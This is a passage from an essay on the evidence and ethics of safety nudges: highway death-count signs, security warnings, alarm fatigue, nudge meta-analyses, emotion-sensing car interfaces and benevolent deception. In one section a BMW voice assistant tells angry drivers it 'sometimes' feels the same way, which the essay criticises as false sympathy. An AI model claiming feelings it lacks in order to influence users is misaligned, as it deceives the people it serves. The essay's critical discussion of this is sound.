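*Messaging and Driving* (Cardazzi, 2021) used minute-by-minute logs from 352 signs on Virginia highways between 2017 and 2020. Safety slogans such as "Click It or Ticket" made no significant difference to crashes or speeds compared with the usual travel times and distances. Signs that switched between two or more pages of text slowed traffic by 2% to 4% and increased crashes over the next 3 to 5 km, adding about 1,875 crashes a year in the state. Cardazzi offers this as another possible explanation of the Texas result, but it is only a partial one, because the number of pages would have to rise with the number of deaths to produce the pattern through the year.

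A Michigan State University study in Michigan found that safety messages had no statistically significant effect on crash rates or speeds. In one part of the study, researchers observed drivers' responses to a sign asking them to slow down and move over for emergency vehicles. Whatever the sign displayed, more drivers complied when the vehicle on the shoulder belonged to the police than when it belonged to the transport department. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Avoid Using Safety-Related Message Content on Dynamic Message Signs* (2022) concludes that signs on their own are not a promising strategy.

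The Virginia and Michigan results do not refute the Texas one. Virginia's signs mostly showed slogans without a death count, and a study can easily miss an effect of 1% or 2%. But neither result supports the original hope that the signs would prevent crashes.

Smaller experiments provide even weaker evidence. In Zhai and Ouyang's *Effects of Nontraditional Messages in Dynamic Message Signs* (2024), 118 people, mostly students, played an online driving game with messages in different tones. Unemotional messages discouraged speeding and humorous ones did not, but humour reduced phone use at 60 to 90 mph and negative messages increased seat belt use below 60 mph. With so many combinations of tone, speed and behaviour, some differences would appear by chance. Players also lose nothing by crashing in a game, so Zhai and Ouyang present the work as a pilot for a larger study.

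Meanwhile, the rules have tightened. In *Official Ruling No. 2(09)-174 (I)* (2021), the Federal Highway Administration told states to use safety messages sparingly, and only to support a wider campaign that includes police enforcement. The current federal sign manual also advises against humour because jokes take longer to understand. According to the City of San Antonio's *No Joke* (2024), this advice rules out a Texas favourite, "Only Rudolph Should Drive Lit".

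### Warnings on a screen

People ignore many computer warnings even though, unlike drivers reading road signs, they have time to stop and think. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people did a banking task while researchers showed them increasingly alarming signs that the site was unsafe. Two thirds of the participants playing a role ignored every sign, as did a third of those using their own passwords. In another study, most people clicked "OK" on both genuine and fake warnings.

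In 2015 a team led by Adrienne Porter Felt of Google reported on a redesign of the warning Chrome shows when a connection may not be private. The team wanted users to understand the warning, or at least to stay safe. It largely failed at the first aim, but many more users turned back. The team credited this increase to "opinionated design", which makes the safe choice the most prominent thing on the page and plays down the unsafe one.

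This is a success if the aim is only to get people to turn back, but users who don't understand a warning can't tell when it is wrong. A harmless site whose owner let a security certificate expire can trigger the same page as a real attack, and a design that works by steering users will turn them back from both. In earlier work, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had rewritten several security warnings so that people responded better, but the new versions did not help people distinguish high risks from low ones.

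Their 2013 experiments tried to draw users' attention to the publisher's name in a software installation dialog. Online workers who believed they were reviewing games reached a site that asked them to install some software. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some workers and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Several versions of the dialog delayed the risky click. One revealed the publisher's name letter by letter over four seconds, one made users sweep the mouse across the name, and one made them type it. The obstacle appeared only when a user moved towards the risky button, and users could always close the dialog.

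The best of these designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. In another experiment, participants saw the same dialog repeatedly until they stopped reading it, and then essential information appeared in a field that had been irrelevant. People with the obstructive designs were two to three times as likely to notice this information when it first appeared as people with an ordinary dialog.

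These designs come close to Klenk's idea of a method that reveals reasons, because they show people the evidence and leave the decision to them. They also delay everyone by a few seconds, including users who are installing genuine software. The experiments do not show how well the designs would work after years of ordinary use, when people might learn to sweep the mouse across a name as automatically as they now click "OK".

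### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue sets in when people hear so many alarms, or so many false ones, that they stop responding. Even an accurate device can cause it, because when emergencies are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that one heart monitor reading in 1,000 shows an emergency, and that the monitor catches 99% of emergencies but also sounds by mistake on 1% of normal readings. In 100,000 readings, it will sound for about 99 emergencies and 999 normal readings, so about ten alarms in eleven are false.

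Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the alarms in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but there were 187 audible alarms per bed each day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. The study did not measure how many emergencies nurses missed because of the noise.

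A maker who fears missing an emergency will set an alarm to sound more readily, and this can backfire. An alarm's protection is roughly the share of emergencies it catches multiplied by the share of its alarms that people act on. To use invented figures again, an alarm that catches 99% of emergencies but gets a response only 60% of the time protects about 59% of patients in danger. A less sensitive setting that catches 90% and gets a response 85% of the time protects about 77%. A designer therefore needs to know how people respond as well as how good the sensor is.

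Alarm fatigue can also spread from one device to another. A nurse who learns to ignore one monitor may ignore the one beside it, and a user who learns to click past pointless prompts may click past a real warning. An exaggerated warning that raises compliance this year may therefore lower it later, as users discover that nothing happens when they ignore it. A fair test of an exaggerated warning would have to run long enough to detect this decline and also measure responses to other warnings.

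Highway engineers follow similar reasoning. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) recommend leaving a sign blank unless an incident calls for a message, since drivers may come to ignore signs that repeat what they already know. In a 1997 survey, 77% of 26 transport agencies did so. The Texas death counts are a partial exception, because their harmful effect was about as strong after five years as at the start. They appeared for only one week in four, so drivers may never have become familiar enough with them to ignore them. Showing a helpful message intermittently could preserve its effect in the same way.

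### How large are the effects of nudges?

Only a small part of the research on nudges concerns safety devices. The largest attempt to pool that research, by Mertens and colleagues (2022), covered more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, equivalent to about six and a half points on an IQ test. But journals are more likely to publish positive results. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, so if journals reject the rest, the published average will be too high. Mertens and colleagues lowered their estimate to 0.31 to allow for moderate publication bias.

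Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) argued in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that the bias was severe. They reanalysed the same data with several statistical models of how journals select studies, and gave most weight to those that predicted the data best. The table shows the average effect in standard deviations before and after their correction. The last column uses only the most precise result from each study.

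| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The article's title slightly overstates its results. For nudges as a whole, the corrected data favour neither an effect nor its absence, and the most precise results favour an effect by about three to one. The evidence against an average effect is strong for information, moderate for reminders and inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice. Maier and colleagues also found that effects vary a great deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an analysis of healthy eating that similarly found a larger effect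 from making an action easier than from giving people information or appealing to their feelings. This pattern suggests that automatic headlights would work better than a sign reminding drivers to switch theirs on.

Correcting for missing studies requires assumptions about which studies are missing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by obtaining every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. Dung reports that the average effect in these 126 trials was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in the academic literature. The government trials averaged about 10,000 participants and the academic studies 484. A typical academic study could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, so it would usually miss a true effect of 1.4 points, or report one only when chance had inflated the estimate.

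A small effect can still be worth having. If a free change to a form raises attendance at a cancer screening by 1.4 percentage points, 14,000 more people in every million will go. But this is much less than advocates promised. Chater and Loewenstein, who had long favoured policies aimed at individual choices, now call the results "disappointingly modest" in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023). Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) make the broader point that there is "no reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions", the title of their paper. Programmes that do well in a first trial also often do worse when governments extend them to more people, which *Scaling Nudges* (2025) calls a "voltage drop", a term from the economist John List.

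These averages are weak evidence about any particular safety device. Maier and colleagues grouped the studies by field, such as food, finance and the environment, with no category for vehicles or alarms. Most nudges also end quickly, unlike the endless chime, whose persistence probably explains much of its effect on belt use.

The October 2026 review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people are more susceptible to a nudge toward something they already wanted, and this finding does apply to safety nudges. It fits Kidd's account of forgetful and determined drivers. It also makes nudges easier to defend but less useful, because they have the least effect on people who deliberately take the greatest risks.

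### The duty to test

Good intentions and public approval are poor guides to whether a safety message works. Drivers have said in surveys that death statistics make safety messages more effective. Illinois's transport department, state police and health department all backed the signs. Hall told the *Wall Street Journal* that he and Madsen had also expected the signs to help. In TheScienceBreaker's *The Dark Side of Nudges*, they argue that even ideas that seem good need testing before anyone adopts them widely.

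The duty to test a safety nudge is stronger when the nudge can harm people other than its target. A driver who crashes because a sign distracted him may hit someone who never saw it. So a test has to count the crashes, injuries or thefts that the nudge is meant to prevent. Compliance is easier to measure, but a warning can raise compliance without making anyone safer, and a message can leave drivers more worried and worse at driving.

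Testing for harm is difficult because the effects are likely to be small. Crash numbers vary by chance, so if two groups of drivers have N crashes each, the proportional difference between them has a standard error of about √(2/N). For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, that difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting a 10% difference therefore takes about 1,600 crashes in each group, while detecting a 1.4% difference, similar to the one in Texas, takes about 80,000. Hall and Madsen had about 850,000 crashes near signs. A single carmaker comparing two dashboard messages, or a hospital choosing between two alarm tones, would have far less data.

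The carmaker should still run simulator studies and short road trials, which can rule out large harms, such as a message that takes drivers' eyes off the road for three seconds. Detecting small effects requires data from many makers over several years, which a regulator is better placed to collect. Until those data exist, a maker has no grounds for claiming a small safety benefit, or for using one to justify deceiving people. If an influence would be wrong without its safety benefit, it needs stronger evidence of that benefit than a harmless reminder does.

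A carmaker that gives different chimes to different drivers is, in a sense, experimenting on them, but giving every driver the same untested chime exposes more people to the same uncertainty and teaches the carmaker less. Some devices don't need such a trial. Nobody should remove the stick shaker, which warns pilots of a stall, from half of all airliners to compare crash rates, since pilots can practise stalls in a simulator and the shaker is meant to draw their attention to the one thing that matters at that moment.

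Road sign messages are easy to test because agencies can switch them on and off. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported that Hall and Madsen had written to all 28 states that displayed death counts, proposing further research, and had heard nothing back. Iowa was posting a new safety message with the running total every Friday. Hall and Madsen had found most of the harm in the first few days of each display, and thought that states showing the count one day a week might do more harm than Texas. Iowa could test whether its count causes harm by leaving the total off every other Friday.

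## May an interface change a user's emotions to keep people safe?

If Hall and Madsen are right, the Texas signs caused crashes because a true number upset drivers. Carmakers and their suppliers are trying to prevent crashes with cars that detect when a driver is upset and calm her down. *Evaluating Emotion Regulation Techniques for Supporting Driving Safety and Performance* (Susindar and Ferris, 2023) cites an estimate that driving in a strong emotional state is ten times as risky as driving sober, alert and attentive. Some of that risk may come from whatever caused the emotion. A driver who is shouting at a passenger is also not watching the road, so calming her might not cut her risk tenfold.

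### From a frown to a softer light

An emotion-aware interface such as the calming cabin works in four steps. The first is collecting signals. Cameras film the driver's face, microphones record his voice, and electrodes on the steering wheel can measure how well his skin conducts electricity, which changes as he sweats. Doerfler and Stark, in *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems*, quote a patent from Affectiva, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The patent lists smiles, squints, furrowed brows, grunts, sighs and yawns among the signals.

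Software trained on earlier recordings then estimates what the driver feels. It may pick a category, such as anger, or rate how pleasant the feeling is and how worked up the driver is. According to *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies* (Braun, Schubert and colleagues, 2019), researchers generally assume that people drive best in a pleasant mood and moderately worked up. An angry driver is too worked up, and a sad one is not worked up enough.

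Next the system chooses a response, such as different lighting, slower music, a gentler voice, a face on a screen or cooler air. Finally it measures the signals again to see whether the driver's state has improved.

In experiments, researchers usually make people angry or sad on purpose and trigger the car's light or voice themselves. The results therefore show only what the response does when the car has judged the driver's mood correctly, and a real car will do worse whenever it misjudges.

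### Voices

Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005), in *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, recruited 40 adults through a temporary employment agency and showed them 37 short film clips, either happy or upsetting. They then drove in a simulator built from a PlayStation 2 racing game while a recorded woman's voice called Chris made 36 remarks, such as "How do you think that the car is performing?" Every driver heard the same words, but half of the drivers in each mood heard them in an energetic, happy voice and half in a subdued, sad one.

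Drivers whose mood matched the voice had fewer than half as many accidents on average as the others. They also talked to Chris more and felt more alert. So a cheerful voice may be wrong for an upset driver. But each of the four groups had only ten people, and the difference in accidents is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nobody drove in silence, so the experiment cannot show whether a matching voice prevents accidents or a mismatched one causes them.

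Jonsson and colleagues concluded that a car's voice should adapt to the driver's emotion, but not too quickly, because a voice that changed mood every few seconds would be exhausting and disturbing. Later work suggests that the manner of speaking can also burden drivers. *Driving with voices* (2025) reported that, among 84 people who heard a voice assistant's reminders in a simulator, a speech style called "Frozen" combined with an alto pitch raised stress and mental load. Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 drivers use a moving simulator with a ChatGPT-based agent, a scripted agent and no agent, the condition missing in 2005. A designer can check every line of a scripted agent for a misplaced joke or a false show of sympathy, but cannot check every reply that an agent composes as it goes.

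### Light and music

Braun and colleagues tested 60 BMW employees. Each spent ten minutes writing about an experience that had made them very angry or very sad, then retold it aloud, alone, while driving behind a white car in a simulator. They did this on five drives, one with no intervention and one with each of four interfaces:

- a strip of light under the dashboard, purple-blue for angry drivers and green-yellow for sad ones
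- an angry or sad emoticon on the central screen
- a voice assistant that offered to play the radio
- an "empathic" version of the assistant, which asked whether the driver was all right and said it sometimes felt the same way.

Drivers ranked the empathic assistant best, by a small margin, and the emoticon worst. Anger and sadness also faded most with the empathic assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both emotions faded even without an interface. None of the interfaces improved people's driving, and the light made it worse by increasing how much their cars wandered within the lane. Among angry drivers, the wandering came close to a level that other researchers treat as unsafe.

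Other evidence on light suggests the opposite. *Nudges-Based Design Method for Adaptive HMI to Improve Driving Safety* (2022), a paper on human-machine interfaces (HMI), cites a study in which angry drivers kept to their lane better under either blue or orange light. Designers usually choose blue to calm people and orange to stimulate them, so if both help, the effect probably has little to do with colour.

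The same paper reports that angry people who choose their own music drive more aggressively than those who listen to music chosen for them. It suggests that the car could replace an angry driver's music with something calmer. That is a bigger step than changing the light, because it overrides a choice the driver has just made. It would still be a nudge if the driver could get the original song back with one touch.

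Berens, Kitting and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Empathy for Emotion-Aware Vehicles*, also found support for music. After trying five methods in a simulator, 18 drivers rated music as the most influential, followed by light, with animated emojis last. But the questionnaire asked only whether they could imagine each method influencing them, and the study did not measure their driving, so it is not evidence that any of the methods improves safety.

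### A scent on the seat belt

Susindar and Ferris had 46 people each complete two simulated drives, one while angry and one while happy. To make people angry, they used red light and a high-pitched ringing that they blamed on a workshop upstairs. To make people happy, they let them win five dollars on a rigged wheel of fortune. One group got no help with their emotions. The other groups got a breathing guide on a screen, calm music, or lavender sprayed on the seat belt cover. Each drive included at least 30 traffic lights that turned yellow as the driver approached.

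| Method | Yellow lights that angry drivers ran | Yellow lights that happy drivers ran |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 47% |
| Breathing guide | 46% | 38% |
| Calm music | 47% | 36% |
| Lavender | 43% | 52% |

Among angry drivers, lavender and the breathing guide produced statistically significant improvements. Among happy drivers, lavender did significantly worse than the other two methods, perhaps because it made the drivers happier. A car that sprayed lavender whenever it detected a strong emotion could therefore make some drivers more reckless.

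These percentages leave out the cases where drivers ran a red light, which was the riskiest choice. After exclusions, the comparison for angry drivers included only about 29 people. Still, this is better evidence than any questionnaire could give that a mild cue can change what people do at a junction.

### When does an emotion fit the situation?

An emotion that makes people safer can still be the wrong one to cause. On Noggle's trickery account, people act manipulatively when they try to give someone an emotion that does not suit the situation. An emotion suits the situation only if it rests on true beliefs and those beliefs justify that emotion rather than another. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it. Peter's belief that she cancelled is true, but it justifies regret rather than anger.

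Noggle adds that emotions direct attention, and that they should direct it to what matters for the decision. Fear of an approaching tornado does this. But suppose Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. Her worry is well founded, but it is irrelevant to the holiday decision.

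Even true safety messages can fail this test of attention, as the Texas death counts did if they distracted drivers from the traffic.

Noggle admits that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. A designer who applies the test will therefore sometimes impose her own view of how upset a person ought to be.

### Fear

Pilots have good reason to be alarmed when the stick shaker rattles, because the danger is real and close. A browser warning that exaggerates a risk makes users more afraid than the risk justifies.

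It can be wrong to cause fear even when the fear is reasonable. In *Oppressive Fear*, Emerick considers both when fear is justified and when people should avoid adding to someone else's fear. For example, a patient at home with a heart monitor may know her condition is dangerous and have already taken her medicine and called her doctor. A daily reminder of her risk of dying would be accurate, and her fear would be reasonable, but the reminder would only make her miserable.

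Fear can also backfire. *Chapter 8*, on emotions, from an open textbook hosted by the University of Minnesota, explains that frightened people may become fatalistic and stop taking precautions. They may also get angry, as when a pedestrian shouts at a driver who nearly hit him. An alarm that startles a driver could therefore cause the anger that a calming cabin is supposed to remove. Including concrete steps in a warning, as Sunstein advises, helps by giving the frightened person something to do.

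### Guilt and shame

A driver who texts at the wheel endangers other people, so guilt is a fitting response. But guilt turns his attention to himself, and at 100 km/h he needs it on the road. It is better to show him a message after he has parked. It might state that he looked at his phone for nine seconds, during which the car travelled 250 metres. This is true and lets him draw his own conclusion. If his passenger was holding the phone, the message would be unfair and annoying, because he has nothing to feel guilty about.

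Making drivers feel guilty may not be the most effective way to get them to drive safely. Jonsson and colleagues mention an earlier study in which telling people about their bad driving helped only if the message blamed the driving environment rather than the driver. If someone brakes late on a wet road, a car could truthfully say that the road is slippery. On a dry road, the more effective message, blaming the road, would be a lie and would spare the driver guilt he ought to feel.

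Guilt is about something a person has done, while shame is about the kind of person he is, often in the eyes of others. Braun and colleagues describe a prototype in which drivers could show approval or disapproval of one another on the outside of their cars. A focus group of twelve BMW researchers ruled out rewards and punishments for their own study because of possible side effects. There is also an objection in principle to shaming drivers, because someone who sees one bad lane change may not know that the other car is carrying a bleeding passenger, and even an inexcusable lane change is weak evidence of bad character.

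A private display of disapproval is milder. *Persuasive Technology To Mitigate Aggressive Driving* (Dittrich, 2020) describes an avatar, developed with Mercedes-Benz, that turns blue and relaxed while the driver behaves well, and red and agitated when the driver speeds, tailgates or insults people. Dittrich tested it with 32 drivers on a motorway near Stuttgart. Each drove a 50 km route twice, a week apart, once with the avatar and once without. An experimenter in the back seat recorded each offence, and software changed the avatar accordingly.

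| Behaviour of the 29 drivers with usable data | Without the avatar | With the avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the limit by 10 km/h or more | 11.4 minutes per hour | 13.5 minutes per hour |
| Tailgating | 9.4 minutes per hour | 12.2 minutes per hour |
| Crossing several lanes in one go | 1.2 times per hour | 0.4 times per hour |

Only the fall in lane crossing was statistically significant, and with eight behaviours tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. Overall aggression was slightly but not significantly higher with the avatar. The experimenters recorded only about half of the speeding and tailgating that the car's own data showed, so the avatar often stayed calm when it should have turned red. Ten drivers never noticed it change. The study is therefore a poor test of whether disapproval works, though it is a realistic test of a system that misses about half of the behaviour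 it is meant to detect.

### Calm that is useful but does not fit

Suppose a lorry cuts in front of a driver and nearly hits him. His anger is justified. If the cabin light softens and he calms down, he may drive more safely, although nothing has happened to make calm the right response. The objection to the fitting-emotion test is that this mismatch hardly matters, and that a designer who has to choose between justified anger and useful calm should choose calm.

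Defenders of the test can accept that calm is useful but deny that its usefulness makes it a fitting response. If someone offered a man £1,000 to be afraid of a teacup, he would have a reason to try, but the teacup would be no more frightening. Similarly, the risk of a crash is a reason to want the driver to be calm, but it does not show that the lorry driver did nothing worth getting angry about. This explains why the driver might feel that the car had taken something from him, as he might if a passenger kept telling him to relax.

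The attention test gives designers a better argument. Anger keeps the driver thinking about the lorry when he needs to watch the traffic. A milder anger that left him free to watch the road would suit the situation better. The argument is stronger still if he is angry with his boss, who is not on the road at all. But it only justifies reducing how much his anger distracts him while he drives, not changing his opinion of the lorry driver or his boss.

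An interface can also give a frustrated driver a reason to be calm. Braun and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and Nass in which a voice in the car described frustrating events more positively, which reduced the events' effect on driving. If the voice says that a lorry driver probably did not see him, and this is likely, his calm is justified. But the car can seldom detect what the lorry driver saw, and a designer who wants results will be tempted to make the voice say it anyway.

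If none of these arguments applies, causing an unfitting calm could still be justified as a pro tanto wrong outweighed by the danger to other road users. This justification requires evidence that the calm prevents crashes, which Braun and colleagues did not find. It also requires that no less objectionable measure would work. An alert that sounds when the driver follows too closely, for example, targets the dangerous behaviour without trying to calm him.

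Calming a driver can also be dangerous. A driver who grips the wheel on black ice is afraid for good reason, and a system that mistook the tension in his face for a bad mood might soothe him when he most needs to be alert. Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, has a patent describing a system that would tell jokes to a sleepy driver. The jokes may keep him awake for a while, but they may also make him feel more awake than he is, when he should stop driving.

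### Affection for a machine

Jonsson and colleagues recommend voices that match the driver's emotion partly because empathy "communicates support, caring, and concern". Someone who feels cared for may listen more readily to a warning. Affection for a machine is not always misplaced, since people are fond of old boats and bicycles while knowing what they are.

The empathic assistant in the BMW study went further by telling angry drivers, "Sometimes I feel the same way." It felt nothing, so a driver who takes comfort in this is responding to sympathy that does not exist. This differs from being moved by invented characters in a film, even if drivers know they are talking to a machine, because a film's audience came to see a story and the driver only got into the car to go somewhere. The false sentence may not have been necessary. Seventeen of the 60 drivers noticed no difference between the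 empathic assistant and the plain one, and twelve disliked the empathic one. A designer could keep the friendly tone and the offer of music but leave out the claim to share the driver's feelings.

It is hard to say how strong such affection is. Dittrich measured drivers' attachment to her avatar by adapting a questionnaire about mothers' feelings towards newborn babies. The average score was high, at 22.6 out of 32, mainly because few drivers felt any disappointment, resentment or dislike. The absence of these feelings after a single drive is weak evidence of attachment. Four drivers did speak to the avatar when it turned angry, and one asked what was wrong with it. Years of daily driving might create a real bond, which the manufacturer could use to sell repairs as easily as to discourage speeding.

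### Cues that drivers do not notice

Engineers have a legitimate reason to prefer influences that people hardly notice. Susindar and Ferris chose methods that take little mental effort because a driver who is already struggling with anger and traffic has little attention to spare. Smelling a scent requires none of the attention he would need for a conversation.

But the researchers also hid the scent's purpose by telling drivers that the cover was there because people had complained that the seat belt was uncomfortable. This is normal in an experiment, where people have consented to take part, but a carmaker that did it would be deceiving its customers. The carmaker could instead explain the scent while the car is parked.

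People may not want hidden cues. Braun and colleagues expected drivers to prefer the light to direct interaction because it would feel less patronising, but the drivers did not. The researchers called the light subliminal, yet a third of the drivers noticed it and found it disturbing. Susindar and Ferris suggest that happy drivers responded to the music and the breathing guide because these were noticeable, so the drivers understood their purpose and cooperated. If so, some of these cues work better when people know about them.

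### Does anyone have a right to their own mood?

Farina (2026) argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that emotions help people work out what they value and what to do. A system that can predict and steer people's emotions can therefore interfere with how they make decisions, and so restrict their autonomy. Farina thinks it would also weaken their control over their own character, which depends partly on choosing which emotions to give in to.

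If this argument applied to every influence on mood, even the boarding music on aeroplanes would be wrong. Farina avoids that conclusion by treating influence as a matter of degree and calling it manipulation only when it involves an injustice, such as concealing one's reasons. She also grants that people might want an application to warn them about an emotion, or nudge them away from it, if that emotion has led them into dangerous behaviour before. Someone who switches on a calming cabin because of a history of road rage is exercising control over their emotions rather than losing it.

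Changing the mood of someone who has not asked is harder to justify. In the BMW study, the empathic assistant offered sad drivers music to cheer them up. But a man driving home from his brother's funeral has good reason to be sad and may not want his mood lifted. If he is driving well, his grief is none of the carmaker's business. If he drifts out of his lane, the car may alert him and suggest that he stop for a while, without trying to make him less sad.

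A right to one's own mood would therefore protect people from interference without their consent, except when they endanger others, so it would not give them a right to drive however they feel. Some drivers already seem to want this kind of protection. Berens and colleagues interviewed 23 drivers and found that five insisted on being able to switch such a system off completely, and four would have liked a physical plug to pull.

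### Misreading the driver

So far we have assumed that the car can detect what the driver feels. Doerfler and Stark report that most commercial emotion-recognition systems rest on basic emotion theory, which holds that people everywhere express the same few emotions in the same recognisable ways. Many psychologists dispute this. A driver may frown because of anger, concentration or sun in their eyes, and some angry people show nothing.

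Bodily signals are ambiguous too. In the BMW study, skin conductance peaked more often in sad drivers than in angry ones, although the usual model treats anger as the more agitated state. Heart rate did not differ between the two groups. Identifying what triggered a frown also does not establish what the person felt, which is the information a car needs. Yet Berens and colleagues consider emotion recognition proven because a 2018 study captured over 2,600 emotional events during driving and linked up to 94% of them to specific triggers.

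Doerfler and Stark cite research showing that facial analysis often fails on darker-skinned people, especially women, and that emotion recognition also works less well on people with darker skin. Suppose, with invented figures, that two drivers are each angry for 20 minutes in every 1,000, and that the software catches 16 of those minutes for each driver. If it mistakes 5% of the first driver's other minutes for anger, it will raise 49 false alarms. If it mistakes 15% of the second driver's, it will raise 147. The car will try to calm the second driver unnecessarily three times as often, and when it treats her as angry, it will be wrong about nine times out of ten.

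How much this matters depends on what the car does next. An unneeded change of light is a small nuisance. Repeatedly telling drivers that they seem angry is insulting and could make them angry. If the record of their emotions reaches the police, the consequences may be serious. Doerfler and Stark point out that American police already stop Black drivers more often than others, and fear that such data could provide a pretext for more biased stops.

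Farina expects accuracy to improve, for example when software is trained on one person's ordinary expressions. But she argues that a system that reads people reliably is also much better equipped to manipulate them. A carmaker that installs a better camera therefore resolves the complaint about false alarms but makes the question of consent more pressing.

### How the firms defend emotion tracking

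Doerfler and Stark examined the patents, technical papers and marketing of Cerence, Affectiva and Smart Eye, the Swedish eye-tracking company that now owns Affectiva. The firms' most common argument is safety. Smart Eye says that traffic kills someone every 24 seconds, and Affectiva says that distracted driving kills nine people a day and injures 1,000. The firms also promise comfort, with seats, lighting and entertainment that adjust to how people in the car feel.

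A company that could prevent some of these deaths has a serious argument, but most of that argument is about distraction and drowsiness, which, as Doerfler and Stark note, have little to do with emotion. A camera can detect that a driver's eyes are closed or pointed at his lap without estimating how he feels. The firms' best evidence therefore supports a simpler product that doesn't estimate emotion, rather than the one they are defending.

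Smart Eye cites the size of its data, which includes 12 million videos of faces from more than 90 countries, as proof of accuracy. More data corrects some errors, especially if earlier collections left out part of the population, but it does not correct wrong labels. If the people who labelled the videos took every frown for anger, adding another million frowns labelled the same way would make the software repeat that mistake more consistently.

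Doerfler and Stark studied what the companies write, not how their products perform, so their analysis cannot show that the products fail. It does show how much the companies want to know about drivers. One Affectiva patent describes an emotional profile of the driver that could include age, religion, race and citizenship, which a car does not need to know to choose calmer music. Cerence also sells a service that reports on drivers' behaviour to fleet managers. Lorry drivers who dislike the camera cannot choose another vehicle, as a private buyer can, because their employer provides it. European law bans emotion recognition at work but makes an exception for safety, which gives the firms another reason to describe their products as safety devices.

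## Must a safety interface be truthful and disclose how it influences people?

Two of the experiments on drivers' emotions relied on something untrue. The BMW assistant claimed to share the driver's anger, and Susindar and Ferris told drivers that the scented seat belt cover was there for comfort. A carmaker could avoid both falsehoods and still not tell drivers that the car uses a camera to choose the cabin light. An interface that misinforms people is harder to defend than one that doesn't explain how it influences them. In their 1999 principles for persuasive technology, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander ruled out misinformation altogether, but let designers withhold an explanation that would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.

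### Benevolent deception

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, defend some deception. They call it benevolent when it is "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer", and they argue that researchers have concentrated on eradicating malicious deception and ignored cases where deception helps the user. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes some of the hundreds of examples Adar has collected. Researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, so that a patient who has come to think of herself as weak pushes harder and recovers faster. The progress bar for a software installation has almost no connection to the time remaining, but it reassures people that something is happening.

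The argument for such deceptions is that a true display can do harm. An accurate reading might confirm the patient's low opinion of her strength and slow her recovery. There is a little experimental support for this. In a study with elderly people, Shim and Arkin (2016) found that a robot's deception could help the people it deceived with a task combining movement and thinking.

Deception can also be gentler than the alternatives. The Benrath Senior Center in Düsseldorf has a bus stop outside that no bus serves. Patients with dementia who wander off, trying to get home, see the sign and wait there until someone invites them back inside. The honest alternatives are to lock the door or have the police search for them. A patient who has forgotten that she lives at the centre cannot make much use of an explanation, so the false sign does little to undermine her judgement. This reasoning does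 not extend to a competent driver or nurse, who could use the truth.

Adar and his co-authors' definition leaves open what the user's benefit should be compared with. When electronic telephone exchanges misdialled in the 1960s, engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed the mistake was theirs, hung up and redialled. This arguably benefited both sides, since it spared callers a confusing message and preserved the phone company's reputation. But a short honest message would have served callers about as well, and they would not have blamed themselves. If a hospital infusion pump garbles a dose and the software presents the error as the nurse's typing mistake, she will enter the dose again and keep using a faulty pump, which could kill a patient.

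### Controls that do nothing

99% Invisible's *User Illusion* reports that New York officials admitted in the early 2000s that most of the city's crosswalk buttons were no longer connected to the traffic lights, even where signs suggested otherwise. Smithsonian magazine's *Does That Button Really Work, Or Is It a Placebo?* explains that computerised controls made many buttons redundant. Others were dummies from the start. Prindle Institute (2016) cites a survey in which 51 of 70 employers had installed dummy thermostats, which reduced service calls by more than 75%.

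A crosswalk button that does nothing might even make people safer. Tal Oron-Gilad of Ben-Gurion University, who has studied behaviour at crossings, says that pedestrians who press a button are less likely to cross before the signal turns green. This may be only because patient people are more likely to press it. If pressing the button does make people wait, the effect depends on their believing that it works, and New York's officials have told them that most of the city's buttons do not. Someone who has learned this may not press the button at a crossing where the light changes only when someone does, and after a long wait may cross against the signal.

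Dummy controls are least acceptable where someone might need a working control in an emergency. A passenger who presses a dummy door-close button in a lift loses a few seconds, but one who presses a dummy alarm button waits for help that nobody is sending when he could be phoning for it.

### Speedometers that read high

United Nations Regulation No. 39, which applies to cars sold in Europe, forbids a speedometer to show less than the true speed but lets it show up to a tenth of the true speed plus 4 km/h more. At a true 80 km/h, any reading from 80 to 92 is legal. The rule allows error in only one direction because no speedometer is exact (tyres wear down, for example) and a reading that is too low leads a careful driver to speed without knowing it. To be sure of never reading low, a manufacturer has to aim a little high.

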